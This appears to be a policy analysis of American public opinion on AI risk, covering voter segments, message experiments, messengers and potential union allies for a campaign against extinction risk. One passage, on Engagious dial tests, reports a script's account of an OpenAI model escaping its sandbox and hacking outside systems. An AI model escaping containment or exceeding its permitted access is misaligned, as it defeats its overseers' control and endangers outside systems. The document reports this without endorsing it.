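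The World Guardians are older, better off and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about AI's effect on the wider world. Of this group, 57 percent worry about AI making decisions in war, 54 percent about its use in politics and 49 percent about it replacing human relationships. Sixty percent think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any group.

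The World Guardians are the closer match for a campaign about existential risk because they already worry about dangers that don't affect them personally. But Seismic did not select either group for its fear of extinction, and extinction came last of the six themes in Seismic's message test.

Trippenbach and colleagues report 20.2 million Tech-Positive Urbanites and 31.2 million World Guardians across all five countries, but give no figures for each country. The five countries have roughly 475 million adults, so the two groups together make up about a tenth. The share among American adults could be well above or below that.

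### The five mindsets in California

*California AI Compass*, a study by the research group Diffusion with TechEquity Collaborative and two polling firms, covers only California but includes more detail about each group. The researchers surveyed 1,400 Californians online in April and May 2025. Like Seismic, they looked for the attitudes behind overlapping answers, in this case using factor analysis. They then used k-means clustering, which sorts respondents into a chosen number of groups by similarity. They tried four, five and six groups and kept five because those were the easiest to interpret.

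| Mindset | Share of adults | Feeling about AI's future | Registered to vote | Want strong laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 72% excited | 82% | 48% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 68% excited | 93% | 70% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 75% concerned | 80% | 81% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 96% concerned | 89% | 82% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | 63% concerned | 83% | 69% |

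The Alarmed Populists look more like a base than like persuadable voters, although the researchers call both them and the Pragmatic Skeptics "shiftable" and recommend that campaigners focus on these two groups. The Alarmed Populists are already almost unanimous in their concern, and they sign petitions, donate and attend rallies about as often as the Hopeful Regulators. They are the oldest of the five groups, 61 percent of them are women, and only 41 percent have ever used a popular chatbot. They are also the group most inclined to describe AI in terms of science fiction, and one of them called it capable of "ending our civilization as we know it". But they are strongly pro-union and anti-corporate, and believe AI will mostly help the wealthy, so the AI populists could recruit them at least as easily as AI safety groups.

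The Pragmatic Skeptics are the youngest group and mostly women. They have practical worries about jobs, inequality and privacy, and the lowest registration rate of the five groups. The Hopeful Regulators vote and want rules for AI, but they are also excited about it, so they would probably be more helpful to a campaign on extinction risk by supporting a bill than by joining a protest.

The Compass and the national polls give conflicting results on age. Among California's registered voters, men under 50 with a degree leaned towards excitement about AI by 24 points, while women aged 50 and over without a degree leaned towards concern by 61. In NBC's national poll, older men were the most favourable to AI and younger voters the least. The questions differed, and the surveys were nearly a year apart. Both found women more worried than men, so sex is a more dependable guide to concern than age.

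### How far to trust these groups

Seismic pooled its five countries with equal weight, so the US counts for only a fifth of the analysis despite having more than half of their combined adult population. Seismic also divided about 10,000 people into twenty groups, which leaves an average of 500 in each, or roughly 100 Americans. A percentage from 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide for planning a national campaign. The Compass avoids the pooling problem by covering only California, but the state is more Democratic than the country and is home to much of the AI industry.

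Both studies also rely on people's own reports of their political activity, which people tend to exaggerate because voting and signing petitions make them look good. The Compass added 200 "tech-savvy" respondents, chosen partly for being politically active, and then weighted the whole sample by sex, age, race, region and education but not by political activity. It may therefore overstate how politically active Californians are.

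Finally, the groups may not last. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same people about AI's effect on the US roughly four months apart, and the correlation between their answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. For views on local data centres, it was 0.55. Some of that movement is ordinary survey noise, but anyone near the border between two groups could easily be placed in the other one next time. Even the Alarmed Populists' answers changed with the wording of a question. More of them thought it unimportant than important for America to advance AI, by 39 points, but when the question added "before China does", more thought it important, by 2 points.

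Although the two studies used different questions and methods, both found heavy AI users who want limits on AI, and older, left-leaning people who distrust the industry and take part in politics. The existence of these two groups is therefore better supported than any of the percentages.

### From agreement to action

A funnel shows how a large number of people who agree becomes a small number who act. It multiplies the share of people who agree by the share of that group who rank the issue highly, then by the share of this smaller group who act.

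By Jain's figures, 270 of every 1,000 registered voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction. About 20 of those 270 (between 10 and 30, allowing for rounding) also put AI among their top two issues. If one in four of those 20 would join a group, give money or call a representative's office, that would be 5 people in every 1,000. The one-in-four fraction is only an illustration, since neither Jain nor anyone else cited here measured it. At that rate, the roughly 170 million registered voters in the US would include about 850,000 such people.

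The result changes a lot under other assumptions. If only 10 people in 1,000 rank AI highly and one in ten of them acts, the result is 1 person in 1,000. If 30 rank it highly and half of them act, the result is 15 in 1,000.

The middle step, ranking AI among one's top two issues, removes the most people, and a stronger belief in extinction may do little to change that. About 7 percent of voters who think extinction is likely rank AI that highly, compared with 5 to 6 percent of those who don't, and rounding could account for the whole difference. If these figures are right, persuading another 270 people that AI will probably kill everyone would add about 5 activists. Getting 20 more of the original 270 to rank AI in their top two would add about the same number. The second approach requires persuading far fewer people, though their priorities may be harder to change than their beliefs.

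### Base and sympathisers

The likely base is the 1 to 3 percent of voters who expect extinction and rank AI highly, or the part of that group that will act. Jain's poll included too few of them to break down by age, sex or party. Judging by the larger polls, they probably lean liberal and consider themselves well informed about AI. They may also be younger than average, but the evidence for this is older and weaker.

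The people most likely to join the base are those who already take part in politics and distrust AI companies, such as the World Guardians and the Alarmed Populists. Many would first have to be persuaded to put extinction ahead of war, inequality or jobs. Until then, they are allies with a different main concern.

Most other worried Americans are only sympathetic. They include the 58 percent of Republicans who told Annenberg that government has done too little to regulate AI, and many young women, who dislike AI intensely but are less likely to be registered to vote. The largest group of sympathisers in California is the Cautiously Disengaged. More than two-thirds of them want strong laws on AI, but many had done nothing political in the past year, such as signing a petition or attending a meeting.

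## Which voters could be persuaded, and by what messages and messengers?

A campaign can try to change what voters think of AI or how much that opinion affects their vote. It would have to start by explaining the danger to an office manager who likes her chatbot and has never heard of superintelligence. A retired machinist who already thinks AI is out of control, but has voted on the economy for forty years, probably won't change his vote if he hears the warning again.

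### Who is unsure and who is already worried

People like the office manager are probably among the 37 percent who told Pew they feel equally concerned and excited about AI, or the 16 percent who weren't sure whether it is moving too fast. Heavy users of AI and men over 50 are among the groups with the most favorable views of it. People can like AI and still support regulating it, as California's Hopeful Regulators do.

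Voters who could be persuaded include the quarter of registered voters who told *The Argument* that AI was likely to cause extinction but left it out of their top two issues, and many of the 58 percent of Republicans who told Annenberg that government had done too little to regulate AI. Those Republicans would vote for a Democrat because of AI only if they cared more about it than about whatever made them Republicans, and saw a real difference between the candidates on the issue. Some of the young women who dislike AI would first have to register to vote.

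The 39 percent of adults who think neither party could handle AI well may not be swing voters, because someone who expects both parties to fail has little reason to vote on the issue. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on extinction risk, thinks this is the main obstacle. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he doubts that the job is to convince people that superintelligence is bad, and says instead that "it's about persuading people that they can make a difference."

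### The Seismic message test

The best-known American test of AI-risk messages comes from the Seismic Foundation. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes.

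Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling. Pollsters call this maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is the percentage of showings in which people chose it as most compelling, minus the percentage in which they chose it as least compelling. A message shown 100 times, and chosen as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 15 times, scores +25.

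| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded more than others |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | Over-65s with adult children |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across its three messages | Women; over-65s with adult children |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often chosen as worst | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often chosen as worst, largely because of one message | Ages 35 to 44 |
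| Existential risk | Lowest | Ages 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. Messages about children did well even among people without children, who ranked that theme second.

MaxDiff is good at ranking messages because it makes people choose between them. If a pollster instead asks people to rate each message from one to five, many will give nearly everything a four. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the test, which is enough for the overall order to be fairly stable.

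However, the ranking doesn't show whether any of the messages works, because one of the 18 would come first even if none had any effect. There was no comparison group that saw no messages, and nobody checked whether respondents later signed anything or called anyone. They were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly.

People found the jobs message the most compelling of four, yet it might not lead them to act politically. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain, so they might respond to the message by taking a course instead of calling their senator.

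The scores also depend on how the messages were written. One of the three mental health messages described a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. That message scored so low that the theme's average rises to zero without it. Three other messages on existential risk might also have scored better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

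A poor average also matters less to an organisation looking for the one or two people in a hundred who might become activists than to a candidate, who needs a message that appeals to most voters. The organisation can use a message that the other 98 rank last.

The message about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than those about inequality and mental health, so not every message about mass death did badly. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans fear what people will do with AI than what autonomous AI agents will do. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that world events had raised the score for weapons.

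### Experiments that measured a change of opinion

To find out whether a message changes minds, researchers need to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't, or at least compare the same people before and after they see it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, made the first kind of comparison to test the AI ethics faction's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, they randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none.

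People who read the extinction headlines rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing such a catastrophe on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result. The drop did not reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measure with 4,800 people.

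A quarter-point effect from a few headlines is small, but it shows that people don't simply ignore the subject. The experiments show that extinction stories don't distract readers, but this answers less of the complaint than the title suggests, because the critics also worry about distracting legislators and funders, whose time is limited.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risk and questioned them before and after. The readers came to see AI's effect on society as worse, and they lost some confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing.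 (Those numbers show how sure one can be that opinions moved, not how far they moved.)

The articles lowered people's opinion of AI, but the result was inconclusive on whether they made people more afraid of humans losing control of it, the outcome that AI safety groups most want people to take seriously. The setting also favoured the articles. Participants earned $16.50 and had to pass a reading test, so they read much more closely than someone scrolling past an advert would. Because Hou and colleagues did not compare this group directly with the others, some of the change could come from people guessing what the researchers wanted.

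Another 718 people in the same study read neutral explanations of AI, either with or without human terms such as "think" and "decide". The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Campaigners can probably worry less about such wording and more about which facts they present.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate rose from about 50 to 57 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates,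 six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people is too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing, but the pattern among newcomers is encouraging for a movement that hopes to reach people who have never heard the argument.

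This audience was very different from the electorate, however. Its median answer on arrival was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers asked a similar question in a 2023 survey. The attendees had chosen to come to an evening event about a book with "everyone dies" in the title. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the matched results, and those who answered the second survey had just listened to the book's co-author for an hour.

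The closest thing to a test of whether messages lead to action is a randomised British trial that Social Change Lab published in March 2026. In the trial, 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index with a top score of 100, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request from the same group, proposed message experiments in both Britain and the United States.

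The index seems to measure each harm relative to the highest, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act on extinction. Still, extinction came last again in a different country with a different method. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. Seismic did not test an environmental message, but the strength of local opposition to data centres suggests that one might have beaten jobs in the United States.

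### How little campaigns usually persuade

People who change their minds after ten minutes of reading may change them back by election day. Political scientists have tested this with field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters and researchers later compare them with voters it didn't contact.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 experiments on campaign contact and advertising, including nine of their own, in *The Minimal Effects of Persuasive Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. When campaigns contacted voters months before the election, researchers often found an effect if they surveyed them immediately, but it faded by election day. Lasting effects were rare and occurred mainly when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard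 to find the voters who would object to it.

Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can persuade voters in party primaries and ballot measures. In a general election, most voters already know which party they prefer, and that loyalty limits the effect of an advert about AI. A Democrat choosing between two Democrats can't use party as a guide, so a new fact about one of them has more influence. Messages from AI safety groups should therefore change more votes in primaries than in general elections.

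Opinions on an issue can also last longer than opinions of a candidate. In an earlier field experiment in Miami, *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla studied doorstep conversations of about ten minutes in which canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Those voters were still less prejudiced against transgender people three months later. Nobody has shown that this works for AI. The method relied on voters recalling a relevant experience, and nobody has lived through a loss of control to a superintelligent machine.

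Reports from people who canvass on AI are more encouraging but much weaker evidence. In spring 2026 a volunteer for Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running in a Democratic primary for Congress, described several shifts of canvassing in Manhattan. About 90 percent of those who stopped to talk had a full conversation about AI. The volunteer avoided technical arguments and used phrases such as "could lose control over it". The volunteer counted four to eight persuasive conversations an hour, meaning ones in which the voter took a leaflet or left contact details and seemed at least 15 percent more likely to vote for Bores.

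If that means 15 percentage points, the volunteer was winning roughly one extra vote an hour, which would be remarkable by the standards of the field experiments. But this estimate relies on the volunteer's own guess, and no one checked how those people voted. They were also mostly educated Democrats who had already stopped for a flyer.

A sceptic also argued that voters may misunderstand the phrase "we could lose control". To most people, AI is already outside their control because employers, governments and large companies decide how to use it. A voter who agrees with the phrase may be thinking of her boss, while the canvasser means humanity losing control of AI. Her agreement may be enough to win her vote for a particular candidate, but it doesn't make her part of the movement's base.

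### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

Those who say no start from the message tests and add reasons why messages about extinction might do badly. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and tend to defend their existing beliefs when reminded of death. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves very quickly feels unrealistic to them. And they engage most with things they can relate to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming her teenager, but has nothing to compare human extinction to. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took these explanations from other subjects and that nobody has tested them directly on AI.

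They also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" remained near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. One boy's death seems to have sent more people looking for information about regulation than a warning about everyone's. (Searches follow the news closely, so this is weak evidence of lasting interest.)

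On this view, a campaign should begin with harms that people already recognise and direct their anger about them towards laws that also help with larger dangers. A law passed after a suicide linked to a chatbot could require safety tests before release, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator that can demand these for a chatbot could later demand them for a much more dangerous system. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that people now worry about jobs and children, but "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet."

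Some also worry that warnings about existential risk could encourage violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written online about existential risk from AI, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was among those who blamed "doomer" rhetoric, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Transformer answers that climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, and that an organised movement gives frightened people something better to do. One case can't settle whether the message was to blame, but opponents of the movement will keep using it as an argument.

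One argument for leading with extinction is that softer messages lead to the wrong laws. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, gives the example of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more plainly that AI could cause extinction. He says the bill instead more or less asked companies for annual safety reports. He argues that if people really thought everyone was going to die, a request for annual paperwork would look "fishy". Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, speaking about AI regulation more generally, warned that it would help China or protect established firms. Soares concluded that they had never understood the issue as one of survival.

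A friend of Soares who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

Soares's other evidence is the response to his book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. He also recalls a dinner where, after others mentioned only modest dangers, an elected official said he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity. These stories suggest that some powerful people will listen to the blunt version of the argument, but they show little about voters. Soares also notes that members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public.

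Soares wants people to say what they actually believe, without being rude or pretending to be certain. He thinks people who consider the danger large do damage when they say it deserves attention "even if the chance is tiny". Most people have heard that form of argument before and learned to ignore it. Another AI safety advocate, replying to his post, agreed that speakers should be confident but warned against treating the danger as obvious, because listeners who don't find it obvious may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid.

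Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign about children could end with age limits on chatbots, which wouldn't stop a company from building superintelligence. Leicht expects that sort of outcome. But a campaign that names extinction and attracts only a few hundred people won't pass any law. The two approaches may suit different audiences. Most of the evidence against leading with extinction comes from the general public, while most of Soares's evidence for doing so comes from officials and experts.

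Some campaigners can start with familiar harms and raise extinction later in the same conversation, so they may not have to choose between the two. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tried this order on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard a script. The script, described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes and ended with specific regulations.

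In the first round, the script supported the catastrophic part with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real event, the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked outside systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

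The incident may well explain this striking result, but Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. The new version admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Engagious also had no control group and did not report group sizes or name a sponsor. Testing the incident's effect properly would require an experiment that changed only that part of the script.

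Participants in both rounds supported specific rules, such as requiring an emergency off switch, and in the first round they did so whether or not they feared catastrophe. A campaign that only needs support for those rules may not have to mention extinction. It would need to make the harder argument, that AI could cause extinction, if it wanted people to put AI ahead of other issues or support a halt to superintelligence.

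### Who should deliver the message

The heads of AI companies know the technology, but they also profit when people think it is powerful. That may be why conservatives in the Engagious groups discounted them, though Engagious did not test this explanation. It also did not test independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, who have less to gain, as messengers. Soares suggests that speakers ask doubters what they know that Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers don't. This might persuade someone who respects scientific prizes but could easily insult someone who distrusts experts. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children worked better when they stated the risk than when they appealed to what others believe.

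Former AI lab employees have inside knowledge of the companies but no longer work for them. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer who left Anthropic in 2022, founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He appeared in a widely watched video with Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary that warns about superhuman AI. The trailer has had 5.8 million views on YouTube. Ladish told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he practises his message on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers, and that when he says "I think we might all die," they usually want to hear more. Their interest is encouraging, but he hasn't measured what they believe a month later.

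Most of ControlAI's YouTube audience comes from creators it pays. It sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's science programme, which drew 1.8 million views. Its other collaborations include "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". AI safety groups have also approached the hosts of *Veritasium*, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. The Future of Life Institute pays for similar work and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on it.

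These numbers are large for the movement but small relative to the US population. They also overstate how many Americans watched, because YouTube's audience is international and some people watch twice. If 40 percent of the *SciShow* episode's views each came from a different American adult, which is only a guess, the video reached about 720,000 American adults, or one in every 370.

The view counts show that a popular channel can bring the subject to people who would never have visited ControlAI's own channel, but not whether the video changed their minds. Green himself leans towards doubting the danger, so his viewers may have heard about it from a sceptic. To measure the video's effect on opinion, ControlAI could ask a random half of a survey panel to watch it, then question both halves a month later.

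Creators can also reach people whom scientists and former engineers usually miss. Janet Oganah makes TikTok videos about AI, mainly in terms of work. Her audience is about 70 percent women and includes many people from the African diaspora. Women worry more about AI than men do, and the jobs theme did best in Seismic's test, so her audience seems a better prospect than people who already follow AI news. Drew Spartz, by contrast, now tells stories about how a superhuman AI might take over. Vivid storytelling did poorly in Seismic's test, but the test used single sentences in a survey, which are a bad guide to how a well-made video would do.

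Sherman would rather recruit ordinary people to speak in their own communities, "not strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language". Research on elections since the 1940s, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, partly supports him. It found that voters take many of their political opinions from people they know and trust, who often got them from the media. A nurse who tells her coworkers what she heard in a video may therefore persuade them more than the video itself would.

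But a movement can't control what thousands of nurses say, or even what its own staff say. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

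## Which unions, family groups and local campaigns are natural allies?

An organisation that already has members can bring people to a cause much faster than a campaign that recruits them one at a time. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. The American Federation of Teachers, one of the country's two big teachers' unions, reports 1.875 million members (AFT, 2026). If one in a hundred of them called their House representative, each of the 435 offices would get about 43 calls on average.

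Four criteria help show whether an organisation would make a good ally. Size is the number of people it can get to act, which is always smaller than its membership. Trust is how far its members and the wider public believe it. Overlap is how much of what it wants would also limit the most advanced AI. Demands are what it would expect in return, such as support for its own bills or silence about an industry its members depend on.

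How much a group's goals overlap with the movement's depends largely on whether the group cares about how AI is used or how it is developed. Most possible allies care mainly about use, while existential risk comes mainly from development. For example, a law that stops a hospital from replacing nurses with a chatbot governs use, whereas a law that makes a company pass an independent safety test before it trains a more powerful model governs development.

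### The AFL-CIO

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, counted 63 member unions and nearly 15 million workers when it launched a set of principles on AI in October 2025. It also has state federations and local labour councils whose staff already know their legislators. AI safety groups would need years to build anything similar. But people join unions for better pay and conditions, so the federation can't assume they will turn out for a campaign about superintelligence.

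In Gallup's latest poll on unions, 71 percent of Americans approved of them and 47 percent wanted them to have more influence, the highest share in at least 25 years. Axios' *Record 47% of Americans want more powerful unions* (2026) reported that 52 percent of Republicans approved of unions, but 49 percent wanted them to have less influence and only 19 percent wanted them to have more. An AI bill might lose some Republican support if voters saw it as a union bill.

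On AI, the AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reports that unions are the only institution with positive net trust, at plus 26 points, and that workers trust unions more than either party to protect them from AI. The AFL-CIO was testing its own agenda, so Gallup is the safer source on how people feel about unions, although its questions were not about AI.

The AFL-CIO's goals overlap only partly with those of a movement on AI existential risk. In June 2026 its convention passed *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), a resolution with eight demands on AI, covering bargaining rights, harmful uses of AI at work, copyright, job training, a voice for workers in AI research, transparency, government purchasing and civil rights. None would limit how powerful a system a company may build. But the resolution also commits unions to stopping the reckless release of "untested and potentially dangerous technologies",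 so the federation could support a law on safety testing without changing its position.

Union leaders' rhetoric on AI is often closer to that of AI safety groups than their demands are. When the AFL-CIO published its principles, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, said that unregulated AI "poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, appeared with Bernie Sanders in April 2026 and called the AI race "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers spoke at the same event and complained that a few billionaires want all the profits. A company could address that complaint by sharing the profits while continuing the race.

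Unions can get laws passed, at least in California. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) announced on 30 September that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed its bills on AI in the workplace. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the AI safety bill. The bills covered different issues, so the contrast doesn't prove that union backing made the difference. But a governor with national ambitions has obvious reasons to keep unions happy.

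The AFL-CIO's condition for endorsing candidates could be awkward for a movement that wants support from both parties. Its convention decided that any candidate who wants labour's endorsement must support collective bargaining, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. A Republican senator who wants strict rules on AI laboratories but opposes union rights would not get its endorsement. Cooperating on a single letter is much easier. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute among the signatories of a May 2026 letter that asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The AFL-CIO's technology institute helped lead the effort.

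### The teachers' union and its call for a pause

In just over six months, the AFT has moved closer to the AI safety position than the federation it belongs to. In May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, told an audience that she was "not calling for a ban on AI or a bonfire of Chromebooks" (Education Week, 2026). In a resolution adopted in July, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the union demanded a tax on technology companies, the right to bargain over AI at work, limits on data centres' energy and water use, and a ban on companion chatbots for children until at least age 16. The resolution does not mention extinction or a loss of human control.

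Weingarten's tone changed after a summer of incidents with AI agents. In her September column, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she asked officials to treat safety as seriously as innovation and wrote that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction". VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quoted that line to its employment law readers.

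On 1 December, Weingarten (2026) called in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier AI (the most advanced systems) where it poses "potentially catastrophic or existential risks". The pause would last until companies had enforceable and independently verified safeguards in place. She also wants a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities, perhaps faster than people can oversee. Both measures govern development, and if governments could enforce them, they would reduce extinction risk far more directly than any of the AFL-CIO's eight demands.

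But this was a statement by the union's president. The July resolution is still the better guide to what the union has agreed as a body, and some members may not know that their president has called for a pause. The test of the union's commitment will be whether the AFT spends staff time on a pause or withholds an endorsement from a candidate who opposes one.

The AFT also works with the companies it wants to restrain. It has partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI. In September it announced a safety and privacy standard with Microsoft for schools (AFT, 2026), and in November a legally binding agreement with Anthropic that covers thousands of schools (AFT, 2026). Weingarten says the pause is not a call to walk away from companies that accept binding safeguards.

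These deals could make the union reluctant to press its partners hard. They could also give the union some power over those partners, since companies that want access to classrooms have to accept its terms. So far the deals do not seem to have softened Weingarten's position. She called for the pause three weeks after the agreement with Anthropic.

Pensions are a less obvious difficulty. In September Weingarten asked the Treasury to investigate whether a collapse of the AI boom could damage her members' retirement savings. A sudden halt to frontier development might cause that collapse, because investors have priced AI companies on the assumption that they will keep growing. A pause before the boom gets bigger might do less damage than a later crash, but a union that campaigns for a pause will have to explain this to members close to retirement.

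### Drivers and nurses

The Teamsters, who are outside the AFL-CIO, have about 1.3 million members, many of whom drive for a living. Their main worry about AI is driverless vehicles. They backed California bills to require a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed versions in 2023 and 2024. Their president, Sean O'Brien, spoke at the 2024 Republican convention, so he may get a hearing from conservatives who would ignore other union leaders.

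The bill O'Brien has endorsed most recently would do almost nothing about extinction. It would make technology companies pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, lists O'Brien and Weingarten among the bill's supporters. The bill might even make a slowdown less likely, because a union has less reason to fight a technology once the industry has agreed to compensate the workers it replaces.

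National Nurses United is smaller, with roughly 225,000 members, but Americans have rated nursing the most honest profession in polls for more than two decades. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that the union's president, Jamie Brown, told the AFL-CIO convention that the promises of easier work came from billionaires with "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us". Nurses mainly want humans to keep making clinical decisions. That is a rule about how AI is used, but it rests on the principle that a person must be able to overrule the machine. Nurses who have overruled a hospital's software could argue for that principle from experience, and it is close to what AI safety groups want for much more powerful systems.

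### Unions that gain from AI

Construction unions have strong reasons to want more AI. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions, reports a combined membership of more than 3 million in the United States and Canada (NABTU, 2026). In March 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI, in which OpenAI would support apprenticeships and the two would work together on matters including "policy development" and "project entitlement" (getting permission to build). A month later, NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026) described a deal to build a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan with more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices.

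Some local unions now depend on data centre work. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites a union official's estimate that data centres account for at least 40 percent of members' hours around Columbus, Ohio. For the electricians of Local 26, around Washington, D.C., it is at least half. After recruiting no apprentices for four years, a boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania was assembling a class of more than 200, because data centres need power plants.

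Other building work has been scarce. Without data centres, private nonresidential construction spending in June 2026 would have been nearly 8 percent lower than a year earlier (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*). An electrician in Northern Virginia who opposes a moratorium on data centres is protecting the income that pays his mortgage, and he would still need another job if a warning about superintelligence persuaded him.

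These unions lobby hard. Levy reports that they worked against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and against a proposal in Illinois to make data centres supply their own energy. In Pennsylvania, state senator Katie Muth said she struggled to win fellow Democrats' support for her bill to regulate data centres because it competed with a weaker one that unions backed.

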